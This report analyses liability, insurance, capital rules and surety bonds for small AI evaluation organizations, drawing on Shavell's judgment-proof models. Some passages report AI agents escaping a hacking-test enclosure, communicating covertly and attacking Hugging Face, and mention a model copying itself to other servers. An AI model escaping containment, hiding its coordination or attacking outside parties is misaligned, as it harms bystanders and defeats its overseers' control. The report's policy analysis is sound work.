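# Professional indemnity insurance and capital requirements for small AI evaluation organizations

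## Small AI evaluators, their money and the harm they could answer for

Professional indemnity insurance pays claims that careless professional work caused someone a loss. Architects, accountants and surveyors buy it, and in the United States it is usually called errors-and-omissions insurance. A minimum capital requirement obliges an organization to hold a set amount of assets before it may practise. Both exist because a person who wins a lawsuit against a firm without money collects very little.

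That problem now faces the organizations that test advanced AI models. Here, an evaluator is an outside organization that tests a model or audits the safety practices of the company that builds it (the developer). Evaluators usually test a model by giving it questions or staged scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. In response to the results, a developer may postpone the model's release or make the model refuse certain requests.

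Several evaluators come up repeatedly in this report. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds AI tools for examining AI systems. Irregular is a commercial testing firm, and AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) works on how outside audits should run. Most organizations in the field are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which describes them as having been in "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until the late summer of 2026.

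Demand for evaluators then rose sharply. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. California passed laws on AI auditors the same year. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models. More people will rely on these organizations' reports, so more people could blame them for a loss. It remains unsettled whether an evaluator has any legal duty to people who didn't hire it.

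### What the evaluators own

The 2024 figures below come from copies and summaries of the public tax returns that American nonprofits file each year: ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* for METR; the filings site Siviq for Transluce and for Palisade Research, a small nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities; and the reference site Longterm Wiki for FAR.AI, a larger safety research nonprofit. The later funding figures come from the organizations' own statements: a METR update of August 2026, an undated Transluce donation appeal from about late 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

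| Organization | Income, 2024 | Spending, 2024 | Net assets, end of 2024 | Later funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6m | $8.2m | $5.4m | about $71m in commitments over six months |
| Transluce (from 29 May) | $6.9m | $1.7m | $5.2m | fundraising target of $11m for the year |
| FAR.AI | $24.3m | $8.6m | $22.5m | over $30m in commitments during 2025 |
| Palisade Research | $3.2m | $1.5m | $2.3m | |

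Net assets (what an organization owns minus what it owes) are the closest figure in these returns to what it could pay toward a court award. METR's net assets would have covered about eight months of its spending at the 2024 rate. FAR.AI was the exception in the group, with enough to cover more than two and a half years of its spending.

The newer figures are much larger, so the 2024 returns don't reflect the organizations' current finances. But a commitment is a promise of future money, and donors make it to fund research. An evaluator that paid two years of grants to a claimant would have little left for evaluations. Some of the support isn't money, and a claimant could not collect it. METR, for example, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model credits from them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of evaluation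 infrastructure, counts such credits as only partly under an evaluator's control because the provider can withdraw them.

The source of an evaluator's income matters as much as its size. METR received 99.7% of its 2024 income from donations and none from fees for services. An accounting firm recovers the cost of its insurance through the fees it charges clients. METR doesn't charge AI companies, so it would have to raise the money from donors or change a funding policy that exists to protect its independence. Transluce is better placed because it earns about a fifth of its funding, and FAR.AI charges frontier model developers for its work with them, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. However, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small assessors that depend on fees become vulnerable to pressure from the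 companies that pay them.

Apollo Research has gone furthest toward operating as a business. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving the charity that had housed it as fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It lists the investors in its seed round but not the amount raised. The new company bought intellectual property from the old nonprofit, whose remaining funds are to keep supporting the nonprofit's mission. Someone with a complaint about an older report might therefore have to work out which legal entity wrote it and which one now has the money.

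Transluce's return shows that it spent $836 on insurance in its first seven months, about 0.05% of its total spending and less than it spent on advertising. The return does not give the type of policy. Those months include the period before Transluce launched publicly, so the figure is little guide to its present cover. It does show that an evaluator can already hold $5 million while spending very little on insurance.

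All of these sums are tiny compared with AI companies' annual revenues, which totalled tens of billions of dollars in 2025 according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the field. They are also small compared with the harm that evaluators look for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An evaluator such as METR could not pay for damage on that scale. One billion dollars is about 185 times METR's net assets at the end of 2024, and would be about 14 times the $71 million in new commitments even if METR had received all of that money and spent none.

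### Harm from a wrong assessment

An evaluator can cause loss in two ways, which raise different questions about fault and payment. The first is through its conclusions. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives little help with hacking, the developer relies on that report to leave out a safeguard, and criminals then use the model against a hospital. The hospital suffers a loss, and the developer may too. An evaluator that wrongly reports a danger may cause its client to lose a launch or a contract, even if no one else is harmed.

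The mistake alone does not establish negligence in either case. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, where that failure harms someone who was owed the care. A surgeon, for example, can lose a patient without being negligent. It is hard to say what a reasonable evaluator would do, because the profession is still working that out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results beyond the setting tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, called tests of more autonomous systems "a mess."

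Standards are beginning to appear. Transluce and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum have released AEF-1, which sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for third-party evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller scheme, with four levels of assurance that show how much an audit took on trust from the company. It puts the best current practice at the lowest level and treats the top two as not yet feasible. Documents like these would help a court decide what counts as reasonable care, but a voluntary standard that few organizations yet meet is weak evidence of what the profession ordinarily does.

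The conditions evaluators work under complicate any finding of fault. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated in their report as significantly worse than human researchers'. In the assessments announced in November, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.

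Mother Jones rightly counts these facts against the assessments' independence, but the investigators' disclosure of how they worked reduces their exposure to liability. A reader who knows that AI agents did much of the analysis has less ground to complain of having relied on it blindly. An evaluator that missed a danger because the developer withheld the relevant logs also has a fair defence if its report admitted the gap, though keeping quiet about it would be careless. This gives some practical weight to the right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", under which OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Brundage and colleagues likewise want every audit report to state what the auditor left out and why.

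The same paper also warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. An outsider who relied on a six-month-old report might have suffered more because the report was out of date than because of any lack of care in it.

### Harm from the testing itself

A loss can also arise from the test itself, without any report. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try, and the attempt may spread beyond the isolated environment built for it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts that they escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorized way to communicate with one another and mounted an attack that lasted several days and eventually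 involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that admissions of similar trouble followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In other cases that year, Meta and Google named Irregular as the testing firm. A firm that runs a test is not necessarily at fault for what happens during it, since the cause might be the evaluator's network settings, the developer's instructions or model behavior that nobody foresaw. But its position clearly differs from METR's in the Hugging Face affair, because METR arrived afterwards to investigate, while a firm that runs the test may have built or configured the enclosure that failed.

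In November 2026 California sued a developer, OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state has yet to prove these allegations. A developer is the expected target whatever the evidence shows, since it has the money to pay an award and the power to change how it trains and tests its models.

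If an outside evaluator had run that test, a claim against it would have been simpler to bring than one over a mistaken report. The victim would know that it had been harmed and roughly what the clean-up cost. The evaluator's conduct would have led to the damage without any decision by a developer in between. Whether the evaluator took enough care would depend largely on how it isolated its computer network, and engineers have far more settled practice for that than for predicting a model's behaviour. Claims over a missed danger could be for much more money, but the claimant would first have to show that a better report would have changed what the developer did.

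Evaluators also hold things worth stealing. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, which began in early May, outsiders repeatedly probed its systems for internal data over a sustained period. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information in either case. After the theft, it tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials, began security reviews of applications that researchers release and extended its monitoring. The potential harm from such a breach is growing. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Deeper access should improve assessments, but one careless employee could then expose a developer's most valuable property, and the injured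 party would be a client with the legal resources to sue.

### Who would pay, and with what

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court might order. This depends on the size of the claim, so an evaluator with $5 million could pay a $1 million claim but would be judgment-proof against a $50 million one.

If the evaluator loses the larger claim, for $50 million, and has no insurance, it pays its $5 million and closes, and the victim goes without the other $45 million. With insurance, the evaluator pays a yearly premium, the price of the cover. Its policy has a deductible of $100,000, the first part of any loss, which the evaluator bears itself, and above that a limit of $10 million, the most the insurer will pay. On the same claim, the insurer pays $10 million and the evaluator still loses its own $5 million, so the victim receives three times as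 much as without insurance, but $35 million remains unpaid. If the claim were for $8 million, the victim would receive full payment under the same policy, and the evaluator would lose $100,000 and stay open.

Before selling such a policy, the insurer decides whether to accept the applicant, at what price and on what conditions. This decision, called underwriting, gives the insurer a reason to ask how an evaluator isolates its test environments or reviews its reports. Insurance also creates a risk of moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. A deductible partly remedies this because the evaluator still pays some of the loss.

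Capital here means the organization's own assets that are available to absorb losses. An evaluator that must keep money in reserve risks losing it through carelessness, but cannot spend that money on researchers. A surety bond lies somewhere between capital and insurance. A third party promises to pay if the evaluator fails in a stated duty, and may then recover the money from the evaluator. The bond protects the claimant if the evaluator cannot pay, but in principle the evaluator still bears the cost.

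### Would liability drive evaluators away?

Brundage and colleagues argue in their January 2026 paper that making small organizations answer for large harms could leave the most dangerous models with nobody to test them. Auditors, they write, typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, and may face liability far out of proportion to their fees and their actual contribution to a harm. A rational auditor might then turn down work on the highest-risk systems, where outside assessment is most valuable. They give the example of a company suing over a good-faith audit whose results provoked a backlash against its products or a fall in its share price.

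Their remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that shields people from legal claims if they meet stated conditions. It would protect good-faith testing under rules of engagement disclosed in advance. Auditors would have to follow responsible disclosure practices, refrain from taking or misusing sensitive information and otherwise stay within the law. The protection would cover both lawsuits and technical retaliation, such as a developer suspending the tester's account. An auditor that wanted this protection would have to show, after the event, that it had met the conditions. Developers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a statute. The proposal also requires that the developer, the auditor or both remain liable for harm within the audit's scope.

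The paper's many authors include two people from the AI Underwriting Company and staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, the last four of which would gain from such protection. Authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. The warning is an inference from incentives, and the passage cites no evaluator that has refused a job. Events since then give it mixed support at best. Four organizations have agreed to work inside OpenAI, and METR's part concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. These evaluators are hardly retreating from the frontier, but that may only mean that nobody has yet sued an evaluator for a large sum, or that the contracts deal with the risk. OpenAI's published protocols have six headings, from scoping to publication, and none mentions indemnity or insurance.

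The argument for a shield is also stronger against some claimants than others. A developer that sues over an unwelcome finding is trying to punish an evaluator for doing its job, and a shield against such suits would make honest reports more likely. But barring claims from people harmed by a danger the evaluator carelessly missed would remove one of the few outside pressures on it to be careful. The condition about gaps only partly addresses this problem, because it would be met if the developer alone remained liable. Victims might still do well, since developers have more money, but the evaluator's reasons to be careful would then depend heavily on the conditions attached to its shield and on whether anyone checked that it met them.

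Even with a conditional safe harbor, an evaluator would still need money to defend itself. If accused of falling outside the safe harbor, it would have to prove with experts and documents that it had followed best practice, in proceedings that might look much like an ordinary negligence trial. Even if it won, the legal costs could be a serious loss for an organization of METR's size in 2024. Insurance could help with those costs if the evaluator could find a policy that covered the claim, but some insurers have begun moving to exclude AI-related harms.

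## How thin assets weaken care, and what capital or insurance changes

Capital and insurance give victims something to collect, but they also change how much an organization stands to lose, and so how much reason it has to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), the standard account of this effect, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000 even if a court awards the full $100,000, so the other $70,000 of harm gives them no financial reason to be careful.

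### Shavell's model

*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) builds on this idea to compare capital rules with compulsory insurance. In its model, a party chooses how much care to take, and each extra unit of care lowers the chance of an accident by less than the one before. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of harm, and h the size of the harm, the total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care minimizes this sum.

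A party with assets y cannot lose more than y, however large the harm. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x) · min(y, h)

where min(y, h) means the smaller of the two amounts. A party that could pay for all the harm faces the same sum as society and takes the best level of care. A poorer party stops sooner, at a point where another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar but would still save society more than a dollar. The less it owns, the sooner it stops.

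Thin assets also distort the decision to take up an activity at all. A party should go ahead only if its gain exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm, but a party with thin assets goes ahead if its gain exceeds the cost of care plus the part of the expected harm it would have to pay for. Some parties therefore take up activities that do more harm than good. Shavell's first proposition covers both too little care and too much activity, and his other four concern capital rules and insurance.

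### A worked case

A hypothetical evaluator has $2 million in assets and a $3 million yearly budget. There is a 2% chance that a mistake in its work this year will lead to $500 million of harm. Extra testing would cost $300,000 and cut that chance to 1%.

The tests cost $300,000 and are worth $5 million to society, because they remove a 1% chance of losing $500 million. But the evaluator can lose at most its $2 million, so cutting the chance of a loss from 2% to 1% lowers its expected cost from $40,000 to $20,000. It would be spending $300,000 to save $20,000, and the saving would be the same if the possible harm were $5 billion.

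Nobody could measure a real evaluator's chances this finely. But whatever the percentages are, the evaluator would bear only $2 million of a $500 million loss, so its financial incentive to test is 0.4% of society's.

The calculation follows Shavell in assuming strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless. A claim against a professional is more likely to be for negligence. Shavell found in 1986 that a negligence rule gives poorer parties a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because a party that takes enough care owes nothing. If a court would accept the extra tests as enough, running them removes the whole 2% risk and saves an expected $40,000. That is still far less than the tests cost, so an evaluator this poor would do better financially to be negligent and risk its assets.

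The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out another complication. Shavell's model treats care as effort, but evaluators mostly pay for care with money, and a claimant can't recover money already spent on testing. If the hypothetical evaluator pays for the tests out of its assets, it has $1.7 million left to lose, and its saving from testing rises from $20,000 to $23,000. This effect could lead some poor parties to take too much care. Shavell notes that it matters less when accidents are unlikely, and here it offsets only $3,000 of the $300,000 testing bill.

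A real evaluator might well run the tests anyway, because its purpose is to find dangers and it might lose donors and staff if it missed a catastrophe, whatever a court decided. The $20,000 measures only what the threat of a lawsuit adds to those motives.

### A capital rule decides who may practise

In Shavell's model, a minimum capital requirement keeps out parties with few assets but doesn't change how much care the others take. This can still help, because the excluded parties would have taken the least care and paid for the smallest share of the harm they caused.

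However, the rule also excludes some parties that should practise. In a footnote, Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but, because accidents are rare, has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay $100,000 to run such a plant should be allowed to do so, but a rule that required $2 million in assets would exclude some of them.

Shavell weighs these effects in his second proposition. A capital rule is worth having if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes any care. Even then, the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. Suppose a regulator starts with a minimum equal to the full harm and lowers it slightly. The newly admitted parties can pay for almost all the harm they might cause, so they take nearly the right amount of care, and the useful ones among them can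 now operate. The slightly lower minimum is therefore better overall.

In the model, wealth is a sign of care because parties are careful only for fear of losing money. This is doubtful for evaluators. On the 2024 figures, a $10 million minimum would have admitted FAR.AI and excluded METR, Transluce and Palisade Research. A regulator could learn very little from those balance sheets about which of the four organizations tests most carefully.

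An excluded organization might also respond by raising money. Shavell argues that this possibility supports a higher minimum, because the rule would shut out fewer useful parties if some could raise what they lacked. If the invented evaluator raised another $8 million and kept it in reserve, it would have $10 million to lose, and the extra tests would save it $100,000 instead of $20,000. It would have more reason to be careful, but its donors would have to give more than two and a half times its annual budget.

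### Insurance with a premium that reflects care

Laws that require insurance usually let a party count its own assets toward the requirement. In Shavell's version of this rule, a party's insurance cover plus the assets it has left after paying the premium must reach a set total.

A thinly funded party has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 insured against the whole $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the victim would otherwise bear. If the invented evaluator did no extra testing, insuring up to a total of $10 million would raise its expected yearly cost from $40,000 to $200,000. A risk-averse party may buy insurance anyway, but Shavell's 1986 paper shows that it will do so only if it owns enough to be worth protecting.

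*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurance must be compulsory to correct the behavior of judgment-proof parties. Trout's reasoning on this point is the same as Shavell's, though his subject is the developers of advanced models. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the market for AI insurance, but the paper states that the company did not fund the research.

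Compulsory insurance can improve care if the insurer can see how careful each customer is and charges careful customers less. The table applies this to the invented evaluator. Its premiums are fair, meaning that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. A real insurer would add its costs and a profit.

| Assets plus cover | Yearly premium without the extra tests | Yearly premium with them | Evaluator's total saving from testing |
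|---|---|---|---|
| $2m (no insurance) | none | none | $20,000 |
| $10m | $163,000 | $81,000 | $100,000 |
| $30m | $571,000 | $283,000 | $300,000 |
| $100m | $2,000,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |

Testing saves the evaluator money by lowering its premium and making it less likely to lose its remaining assets. With a total of $10 million, testing still costs three times what it saves, and it pays for itself only once the total reaches $30 million. That threshold would fall to $15 million if the evaluator faced negligence claims instead and courts accepted the tests as sufficient care.

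The table also shows why a regulator can't simply demand full cover. At $100 million of cover, an evaluator that skipped the tests would owe a premium equal to its entire assets. Insurance against the whole $500 million would cost about $5 million a year even with the tests, which is more than the evaluator's assets or its yearly budget. Under Shavell's third proposition, the best required total may be lower than the possible harm, because a higher one could exclude parties whose work is worth its risks. It should never exceed the possible harm, since parties would then spend too much on care.

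According to his fourth proposition, the best insurance rule does better than the best capital rule as long as insurers can observe how much care parties take. If the best capital rule sets a minimum of, say, $1 million, a regulator could replace it with an insurance rule strict enough that the premium for the required cover is also $1 million. Both rules exclude anyone with less than $1 million. But parties with somewhat more now have to insure, so they pay for more of the harm they might cause, and they take more care because care lowers their premium. The richest parties don't need insurance and behave as before, so the new rule makes some parties more careful without making any less careful.

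### Insurance with a premium that ignores care

Shavell's conclusion changes if the insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. Whether it applies to evaluators therefore depends on whether insurers could judge their methods, which is a practical question for later.

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator must have $10 million in assets and insurance cover combined, and its insurer charges about $163,000 whether or not it runs the extra tests. That leaves the evaluator with about $1.84 million. The tests cut its chance of losing that money by one percentage point, so they save it about $18,400 in expected losses, compared with $20,000 if it had no insurance. The insurance makes more than $8 million of cover available to victims but slightly reduces the evaluator's incentive to be careful.

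Shavell distinguishes this effect from ordinary moral hazard. A $500 million claim would take everything this evaluator has, with or without insurance, so moral hazard does not arise. The evaluator's incentive to take care falls only because paying the premium has left it with less to lose.

Ordinary moral hazard is much stronger for smaller claims. Suppose the same tests would also cut the chance of an $8 million claim by one percentage point. An uninsured evaluator would lose its $2 million to such a claim, so the tests would save it another $20,000 in expected losses. If its policy covered everything above a $100,000 deductible, they would save it only $1,000. A premium that ignores care therefore weakens precautions against moderate accidents the most, because an uninsured evaluator would have had a lot to lose from them.

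Shavell's fifth proposition is that compulsory insurance may be better or worse than a capital rule when insurers cannot observe how much care a party takes. He proves this with an example of each. In the example where insurance is better, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, and care makes no difference. Some parties gain 15 from the activity and others gain 5, so only those who gain 15 should take part. A capital rule must require assets of 50 to make the others drop out, which also excludes useful parties that own less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full harm costs each party 10, so those who gain 5 drop out, while useful parties with assets as low as 10 can stay.

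In the other example, a party with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 on care to cut the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. This reduces its expected loss by 2.50, so taking care is just worthwhile. If the party buys insurance, the premium reduces the assets it has left to lose, so care saves it less than 2.49 and it stops taking care. Shavell chose these numbers to show that insurance can do worse, and they are little evidence of how often it would. For the evaluator, a premium that doesn't depend on care reduces the incentive to guard against the catastrophic claim by $1,600, while one that does raises it by $80,000. Neither is enough to change the decision at a total of $10 million.

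An insurer that cannot monitor an evaluator's work might still examine what it did after an accident. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, notes that a policy can refuse payment if the customer failed to take a stated level of care, which gives the customer a reason to take it. But if the evaluator was careless anyway and the insurer refuses to pay, the victim can collect only from the evaluator's own assets, which may not cover the loss.

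The same paper discusses banning liability insurance, as the Soviet Union once did. A ban would restore the evaluator's full $20,000 incentive to avoid the $8 million claim, but the victim would collect $2 million instead of the full amount.

Even when insurance does not increase care, it gives victims more money. Shavell doubts that this justifies requiring it, because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. He cites an American study in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid, while lawyers and others took the rest. His argument is less persuasive when victims have no other source of compensation, though in the invented case even $10 million would be only 2% of their loss.

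### Precautions that limit the damage

The precautions discussed so far make an accident less likely, but others make it less harmful. For example, an evaluator that tests a model's hacking ability might monitor the test closely and install a reliable way to shut the test down, so that an escaped model does less damage. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) adapted Shavell's model to such precautions and found that the judgment-proof problem becomes more severe.

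Suppose there is a 2% chance that a test escapes, whatever the evaluator does. An uncontrolled escape would cause $20 million of damage. Monitoring and a shutdown system would cost $50,000 and limit the damage to $4 million, which would reduce the expected damage by $320,000. An evaluator with only $2 million in assets would gain nothing from this spending, because an escape would wipe out its assets with or without the controls.

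An evaluator with $5 million could pay the $4 million and keep $1 million. But a 2% chance of keeping $1 million is worth only $20,000, less than the system's $50,000 cost, so this evaluator doesn't buy it either. The system pays for itself only once the evaluator owns $6.5 million. In Kim and Koh's model, this threshold always equals the reduced harm plus the ratio of the cost of care to the chance of an accident. Parties take full care if their assets are above the threshold and none if they are below it.

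This changes which parties a regulator should admit. Shavell would always admit parties whose assets fall just short of the possible harm, because they take nearly the right amount of care. Kim and Koh's version has no such parties. If careless operators would do enough damage, the best capital rule excludes everyone below the threshold, so the required minimum can exceed the harm a careful party would cause. In the example, the minimum could be as high as $6.5 million, although a careful evaluator would cause only $4 million of damage.

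Kim and Koh also allow parties to meet the requirement with insurance. They find that this serves society at least as well as a capital rule, and usually better, provided that the regulator sets the required total at least as high. However, their insurance pays a fixed sum after any accident, so a party that limits the damage to less than that sum keeps the difference, whereas a normal liability policy pays only the actual loss.

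This difference determines whether the evaluator in the example would install the shutdown system. To reach the $6.5 million threshold, the evaluator with $2 million would need about $4.6 million of cover, at a premium of about $92,000. Under Kim and Koh's policy, the $50,000 system would just pay for itself. Under a liability policy with the same premium for everyone, the system would save the evaluator only about $38,000, so the evaluator would not install it. A premium discount of about $12,000 for having the system would make up the shortfall.

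These papers conflict less than Trout suggests. Trout reads theory as tending to favor capital where care affects the chance of an accident and insurance where care affects its size. But Shavell also prefers insurance when the insurer can observe care, and Kim and Koh's case for insurance depends on a policy that avoids moral hazard. For either kind of precaution, an evaluator's incentive depends mainly on whether its premium falls when it takes more care.

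### Claims by developers and claims by outsiders

The model so far has assumed that the victims are strangers to the party that harms them. When the victims are its own customers, Shavell (2002) argues instead, in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, that capital rules generally do more harm than good, because customers can protect themselves through the price they pay.

An evaluator's customer is usually the developer. Suppose a wrong report could cost the developer $50 million, perhaps because it cancels a launch that was safe. The evaluator could pay only $2 million, leaving the developer to absorb the other $48 million. Extra tests that cut the chance of a mistake by one percentage point are then worth $480,000 to the developer. If those tests cost the evaluator $300,000, the developer can raise the fee by more than that and both come out ahead. No regulator needs to be involved, and a capital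 rule could only prevent the developer from hiring an evaluator it was happy to use.

This works less well if the developer can't tell how careful the evaluator is, because the developer won't pay more for care it can't see, and so the evaluator takes too little. Yet Shavell finds a capital requirement undesirable as long as customers know what the firm owns. They can infer that a firm with few assets has little reason to be careful, and hire it only if the work is worth the risk.

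It also matters little if assets are private at first, because the richest firms will publish theirs so they can charge more. Customers then become suspicious of firms that stay silent, which gives the richest of those a reason to publish too. Shavell allows an exception where firms have no credible way to disclose their assets. Customers might then avoid good and bad firms alike, and a minimum asset requirement could restore their confidence. But a government that can check assets well enough to enforce a minimum could publish them instead.

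Developers fit this description fairly well. They can read a nonprofit's tax return or ask a company for its accounts, and their lawyers can write an insurance requirement into the contract. METR is a harder case because it charges no fee that a developer could raise or lower, although a developer that distrusted its work could still refuse it access. Overall, there is little reason to make insurance compulsory to protect developers.

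Outsiders have none of these defenses. A hospital that criminals attack using a model the evaluator misjudged does not choose the evaluator or negotiate its fee, and neither does a bystander like Hugging Face. The developer will pay for care that protects its own interests, but it has much less reason to pay for care that protects outsiders.

Trout makes a similar distinction for developers. He finds that insurers have limited room to improve safety when the victims are customers, and the most room in rare accidents that cause outsiders more than $100 million of harm. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

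Others, such as an investor or a business that relies on a published report without having paid for it, have more protection than the hospital but less than the developer. They cannot bargain over the evaluator's fee, but they can look at the evaluator's finances and decide how much to trust the report.

If a compulsory policy has a single yearly limit, a large claim from the developer could use up the cover before an injured outsider files a lawsuit. A rule meant to protect outsiders would have to reserve some of the cover for them.

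### A public benefit cannot pay a premium

Shavell worries that compulsory insurance will exclude people whose activity is valuable but who can't afford the premium. A driver, for example, may benefit greatly from driving but can't pay an insurer with that benefit. Shavell thinks businesses are different because their gains are in money, so a business whose activity is worth its risks should be able to borrow against future profits to pay the premium. Full compulsory insurance would then exclude no worthwhile business, and would be desirable if insurers can observe how much care the business takes.

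A nonprofit evaluator resembles the driver in this respect, even though it is an organization. When it finds a dangerous flaw, most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk, and no bank will lend against that benefit. A commercial evaluator such as Irregular could try to recover its premium through fees, but those fees would reflect the work's value to developers, not its value to the public.

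Shavell's argument that parties with few assets engage in too much risky activity is also weaker for evaluators. In his model, the party receives all the benefit of its activity but doesn't pay for all the harm. An evaluator may also avoid paying for some of the harm, but it receives only a small part of the benefit. It may well do too little evaluation, and a large premium would lead it to do even less.

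Donors or developers could pay for the insurance, but how they paid would affect the evaluator's incentive to run the extra tests. Under the $30 million requirement in the table, if a donor gave the evaluator a fixed grant of $571,000 for insurance, an evaluator that ran the tests would pay a premium of only $283,000 and could put the remaining $288,000 toward them. If the donor instead agreed to cover whatever the insurer charged, the donor would receive the saving and the evaluator would have almost no financial reason to run the tests.

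### The developer decides what happens next

In Shavell's model, a party that takes more care directly reduces the chance of harm. An evaluator's report reduces it only if the developer acts on the report. The worked case assumes the developer always acts on warnings. If it acted on only half of them, the extra tests would prevent half as much harm, and their value to society would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. The evaluator's own saving would also halve, to $10,000, if courts made it pay only where a better report would have prevented the loss. The extra tests would then pay for themselves only if the evaluator had at least $60 million at stake, twice the earlier figure.

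One response is to make the developer pay whatever the evaluator cannot. Shavell discusses this kind of vicarious liability in cases such as a general contractor that is liable for a small firm working on its project. It makes much larger assets available to pay claims, and it improves care when the richer party can watch the poorer one and insist on precautions. A developer is well placed to do both. But an outside evaluator is useful because the developer does not control it, and a developer liable for the evaluator's mistakes would have good reason to demand more control.

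The developer's role also affects whether excluding an evaluator through a capital rule reduces harm. In Shavell's model, exclusion can be beneficial because a party that stays out of an activity causes no harm. This is roughly true of a dangerous hacking test. If an evaluator with few assets may not run the test, either nobody runs it or a richer evaluator or the developer does, and each of them has more to lose if it goes wrong. But if the rule excludes an evaluator that only writes reports, the developer can still release the model that evaluator would have examined, with one fewer outsider looking for its flaws.

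## Minimum capital and surety bonds in practice

A regulator that wants financial backing for an evaluator's work can let a third party provide it. Oil and gas companies in Texas, for example, may back their obligations with a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the industry. A simpler rule would count only an organization's own assets. These arrangements differ in how much money they tie up and in who loses it after a mistake.

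### Four ways to put money behind a promise

Suppose a rule requires the hypothetical evaluator, which has $2 million in assets and a $3 million yearly budget, to provide $1 million of security.

Under a net-worth test, the evaluator shows the regulator accounts in which its assets exceed its debts by at least $1 million. No third party guarantees payment, so a victim of the evaluator's mistake has to sue and then share whatever the evaluator still owns with its other creditors. The test costs little beyond an accountant's fee, but the evaluator can't spend its last $1 million, even in a year when grants arrive late. The test's weakness is that an evaluator that passes in January may be broke by December, while a victim may need years to win a case.

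A trust deposit removes that risk. The evaluator hands $1 million to a trustee, usually a bank, which holds it under written terms. The trustee pays a victim who presents a final court judgment, and returns what is left once the evaluator has stopped practising and the time for claims has passed. The evaluator bears the loss. It may keep the interest, but it cannot use the deposit, which equals a third of its yearly budget.

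A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a named beneficiary who presents certain documents. The bank checks only the documents, not whether the evaluator did anything wrong. Once the bank has paid, the evaluator owes it that amount. The bank charges a yearly fee and may want cash as collateral from a customer with few assets. If the bank wants collateral for the full amount, the evaluator has in effect made a deposit and pays a fee on top.

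Because the bank checks only the documents, the choice of which ones to require matters a great deal. If the beneficiary were a developer that could draw on the letter simply by stating that the evaluator had broken its contract, it could take the $1 million because it disliked a finding, and the evaluator would have to sue to get the money back. Requiring a final court judgment among the documents would prevent this.

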